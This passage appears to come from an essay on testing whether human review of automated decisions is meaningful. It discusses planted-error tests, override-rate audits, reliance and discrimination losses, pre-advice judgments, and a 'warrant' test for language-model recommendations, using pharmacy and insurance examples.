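Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Human review could still be useful, because people working with AI can do worse than the best person and still do better than the AI alone. Combining the two tended to help when the AI was no better than the people. Since nobody outside UnitedHealth knows how accurate nH Predict is, we can't tell from these studies whether UnitedHealth's doctors would improve on it.

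The criticism applies most strongly to rules that an employer or insurer can satisfy with a signature. According to a commentary on the Uber case in the National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendations will probably not satisfy Article 22, and a reviewer needs enough information and authority to depart from them. Under SB 947, the employer in the warehouse example could truthfully tell the worker that a human had corroborated the output, even though the reviewer had read only the faulty log.

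Lawmakers could instead let companies automate these decisions openly and charge them for the mistakes. The charge would have to be large, because most mistakes are never discovered. If patients appeal only 5% of wrong $350 refusals and win every time, the plan gains an average of $332.50 per wrong refusal. To cancel that gain, it would have to pay about $6,650 on top of the bill for each reversal. Such a charge would also punish insurers for refusals that were reasonable until the patient supplied new evidence. If an outside auditor checked refusals at random and found half of the wrong ones, a charge of $350 on top of the bill for each one found would be enough.

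## How to test whether reliance is well founded

An auditor who re-examines a random sample of an insurer's refusals can estimate how many were wrong. The sample does not show whether the doctors who signed the refusals improved on the software's decisions, or whether the insurer would stop following the software if it got worse. Answering those questions requires other tests. An organisation can run most of them on its own records, but each test can mislead when used alone.

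### The machine, the people and both together

The most direct test is to give the same cases to the machine alone, to people alone, and to people with the machine's help. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 past prescriptions for which it knows the right dose. Pharmacists alone get 940 right, pharmacists with a dose checker get 960, and the checker alone gets 970. A hospital that did not test the checker alone would conclude that the pharmacists and the checker work well together, when the pharmacists are making the checker's results worse.

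*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro et al.'s review found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23, and that the losses were in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains.

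Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern is not limited to older systems. But only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) came with a measurement of the AI alone, so we cannot tell from the rest whether the AI would have done better without the person.

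The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide for any one hospital, so each hospital has to test its own cases. Prescriptions with a known right dose may be easier than the rest, and pharmacists who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than usual. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its performance, because it may have been lucky. The hospital can avoid this by picking the better performer on one set of cases and making the comparison on another.

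### Planting known errors

The hospital can measure the catch rate directly by planting wrong doses among the checker's outputs and counting how many the pharmacists correct, as long as someone intercepts the rest before they reach a patient. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends repeating such tests, since people stop checking when a system is nearly always right, and planted errors give them something to find.

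Planting only a few errors gives a poor estimate of how often a person catches them. A pharmacist who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. In a study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester, which was enough to measure the group's catch rate but not any individual's.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones, a ratio originally designed for software flaws. If pharmacists miss 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the checker's own, the ratio is 3, and the relevant catch rate is 40% rather than 80%. To calculate the ratio, the hospital needs a sample of the checker's real errors, perhaps from a panel that re-examines randomly selected prescriptions.

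A reviewer who rejects every automated decision will catch every error, so the hospital has to count, in the same test, how often reviewers override correct decisions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people each made 24 judgments about art with advice from an AI, which was wrong five times. Those who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice.

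### Comparing overrides with errors

Some tests need no planted errors. Suppose the dose checker gets 3% of 1,000 prescriptions wrong, and a pharmacist catches half of its errors. The pharmacist should then override it about 15 times, plus any false overrides. If the records show none, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each prescription has a 3% × 50% = 1.5% chance of being an error that the pharmacist catches.
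2. The chance of no such catch on one prescription is 98.5%.
3. The chance of none in 1,000 is 0.985 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 3 in 10 million.

The pharmacist is almost certainly not catching half the errors. Even over 200 prescriptions, a pharmacist who did would have only about a 5% chance of making no overrides. But if the checker erred only once in 1,000 prescriptions, the same pharmacist would have a 61% chance of making no correct overrides over the full audit, so their absence would be weak evidence. The audit depends on an accurate measure of the checker's error rate and assumes that errors do not come in clusters.

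Even if the pharmacist made 15 overrides, the auditor would have to check whether they were right. Someone who knew about the audit could override 15 prescriptions at random, which would on average fix fewer than one error and change more than 14 correct doses.

### Timing the reviews

Ghanem also suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time available for the decision. If a competent reviewer needs longer, asking them to approve each case is pointless, and people should instead set limits on the machine in advance.

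The hospital could find out how long a competent review takes by giving experienced pharmacists cases with planted errors and no time limit, then noting when extra time stops raising the share of errors they catch. A review much shorter than that is strong evidence of deference, but a long one is only weak evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

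Auditors should compare times separately for easy and difficult cases, because an overall median can hide rushed decisions on the difficult ones. Suppose 900 prescriptions need five seconds each and 100 need three minutes. A pharmacist who spends five seconds on every prescription has the same median time as one who spends three minutes on each difficult one.

### Recording the reviewer's judgment first

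If reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, the organisation can tell what the machine changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter:

| First judgment | Machine's advice | Reviewer keeps first judgment | Reviewer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

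When the first judgment and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine.

Two rates summarise the table: how often people keep a right answer when given wrong advice, and how often they give up a wrong answer when given right advice. In Liu's reanalysis, these averaged 67% and 31% for the art judgments. In a dermatology experiment, whose participants had on average 15.5 years' experience in the field, they averaged 85% and 10%. The dermatology group resisted bad advice well but also rejected nine out of ten useful corrections, which a test using only wrong advice would not have shown.

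Recording people's judgments before they see the advice also separates the harm done by bad advice from the difficulty of the case. Liu describes a trip-planning experiment in which final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Accuracy had differed in much the same way before anyone saw the advice, and on average the advice lowered it only from 47.3% to 45.7%. Final accuracy alone would therefore have exaggerated how much the versions differed in leaving people open to bad advice.

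The method takes time, so it cannot work in a five-second window, and a hurried reviewer may type any answer just to reveal the machine's. It also changes the behaviour it measures. Ghanem cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on a machine uncritically if they have to commit to their own answer first, so the results may overstate how critically people treat the machine's answers in a workplace that normally shows them straight away.

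### Why agreement and stated trust are poor measures

Organisations often track how frequently staff agree with a system because it is easy to count, but the agreement rate doesn't measure whether staff reject the right outputs. Suppose an automated checker gets 30 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and two pharmacists each accept 970 outputs, an agreement rate of 97%. The first rejects exactly the 30 wrong outputs and leaves no errors, while the second rejects 30 at random and leaves about 58, because they accept about 29 wrong outputs and reject about 29 correct ones.

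A rising agreement rate can mean that people are accepting more of a system's errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed.

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether their reliance on it is well founded. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was easy to reach and they did not risk looking foolish. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans (2022) varied the accuracy of an AI adviser in a game about drilling for oil. Players' behavior reflected the adviser's accuracy better than their stated willingness to accept such a system did.

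Better self-knowledge may not help either. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial helped people judge their own performance on logic problems more accurately. The tutorial had no measurable effect on how often they reached the right answer when the AI was wrong.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A reviewer can use a machine poorly by following it too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these faults. It defines a reviewer's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the machine's answer, and compares the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the reviewer and the machine are to be right in each kind of case.

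Suppose a pharmacist's first judgment and the checker's output disagree on 100 prescriptions, and one of them is always right. On 40, the pharmacist has information that the checker lacks, and is right 24 times to the checker's 16. On the other 60, the checker is right 54 times and the pharmacist 6. The measure then works like this:

1. **Baseline.** Always following the checker gives 70 right decisions and never following it gives 30. The baseline is the better of these, 70.
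2. **Benchmark.** The ideal decision-maker follows the checker on the 60 and the pharmacist on the 40, which gives 54 + 24 = 78.
3. **Reliance loss.** This is how far the ideal decision-maker's score would fall if they had to follow the checker as often as the real person does.
4. **Discrimination loss.** This is the rest of the gap between the real person and the benchmark, which comes from following the checker in the wrong cases.

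| How the pharmacist decides | Follows checker | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideally | 60 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows too often, but chooses the cases well | 80 | 74 | 4 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows the ideal number, chosen at random | 60 | 54 | 0 | 24 |

The last pharmacist has the ideal reliance level and the worst results. Telling this pharmacist to trust the checker less would make the results even worse, whereas always following it would produce 16 more right decisions. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline (8 here) to compare different tasks.

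In an experiment with law-school admission questions, the researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The measure showed that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so they needed help recognising when the AI was likely to fail. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human judgments, which is a good reason to drop the human check.

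The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that fits past cases closely will treat luck as something the ideal person could have known. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound, and they also need to know the right answers to do this.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Often nobody finds out. A company that hires one candidate never sees how the other would have done. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging a language model's recommendation by how far it holds up when the question changes. They call this range of support its *warrant*, and estimate it with four tests. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students:

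1. **Repetition.** Ask the same question again, ten times in their study.
2. **Rewording.** Reverse the order of the options, or ask which is worse.
3. **Narrowing.** Ask about a more specific group, such as engineering students.
4. **Extension.** Ask about a broader or related group, such as high-school students.

A recommendation that changes when the user repeats or rewords the question has *no warrant*. If it changes only when the question is made more specific, it has *conditional warrant*, and the user should find out which specific case applies, such as which kind of student is buying. If it changes only when the question is extended to related ones, it has *basic warrant*, which is enough for the original question but not for the related ones. If it changes in none of these tests, it has *strong warrant*.

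The tests found problems that the models' own confidence did not reveal. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but changed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded. Across 100 questions, the share of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25% for the best model to 81% for the worst.

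Vardi and Sedoc could not check warrant against the truth, so they looked for indirect evidence. People agreed with one another more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant, and this pattern was clear for six of seven models. But people can agree and be wrong. A better check used 40 questions whose level of warrant experts had set or confirmed in advance. The six models tested matched the expected level exactly on 30% to 60% of these questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On the questions where experts had a preferred option, every recommendation rated as having some warrant matched that option.

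The tests are better at exposing weak recommendations than at confirming good ones. A model that always favours graduates of famous universities will give the same answer however anyone words the question, so its recommendation will appear strongly warranted even though it reflects a prejudice. Vardi and Sedoc call such a model "stubborn" and suggest first trying models on varied questions to find any that give nearly everything the same rating. A model may also fail the tests because the options are almost equally good, in which case choosing either does little harm.

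### Would people still defer after bad news?

None of these tests shows why people defer. People who defer merely because it is convenient would keep doing so after learning that the system had become less reliable, so the obvious test is to tell users that it has and see whether they follow it less.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test. Participants read transcripts of a television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. They guessed who was truthful, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and only some participants knew its accuracy. Those participants relied less on the 20% and 40% AIs than uninformed participants did, and just as much on the 60% AI. Uninformed participants with the 20% AI ended up less accurate than they had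 been on their own.

These people had been following a bad adviser because they overestimated it, and they largely stopped when they learned how bad it was. But they had already made their own guess, so following the AI saved them no work. The experiment is therefore little help in understanding people who defer to avoid judging for themselves. It also compared groups of people who had different advisers, and nobody saw a system get worse.

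Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 problems. The share of good final moves dropped from 70% to 21% over the next five problems and recovered only to 33% in the last five. Of 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough for a fair comparison, four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

Unfounded reliance may come from slow learning rather than convenience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each. People revised their estimates of its accuracy about half as much as the evidence justified, and carried part of their opinion of it from one task to the next. Those estimates largely determined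 whether they used its answers. A system that gets worse at one task can therefore keep people's confidence because it did well at another.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that 67% of the reported estimates did not change at all after feedback. Rounding may explain some of this. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 80%, and gives that opinion the weight of ten observations, should move only to 82% after seeing it succeed. A failure should lower the estimate to 73%, a change that rounding is less likely to hide.

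*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a finding that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. An organisation that runs the changed-reliability test should therefore state the new error rate plainly and check that staff have understood it. It should run the test in a simulation, because falsely telling staff that a live system has become less reliable could make them reject good outputs and so harm people.

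If deference does not fall, convenience is only one possible reason. Repeating the test with one thing changed can help to identify it:

| Change to the test | Likely reason for deferring, if deference now falls |
|---|---|
| Make checking much quicker | Saving effort |
| Promise not to penalise staff who depart from the system | Avoiding blame |
| Provide a better alternative | Having nothing better to follow |

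Staff may still behave better in a simulation than at the end of a long shift, and the simulation won't test managers who choose a system to save money. An outsider can instead look for a time when the system got worse, such as after a faulty update, and check how long managers took to change how staff used it once they knew.
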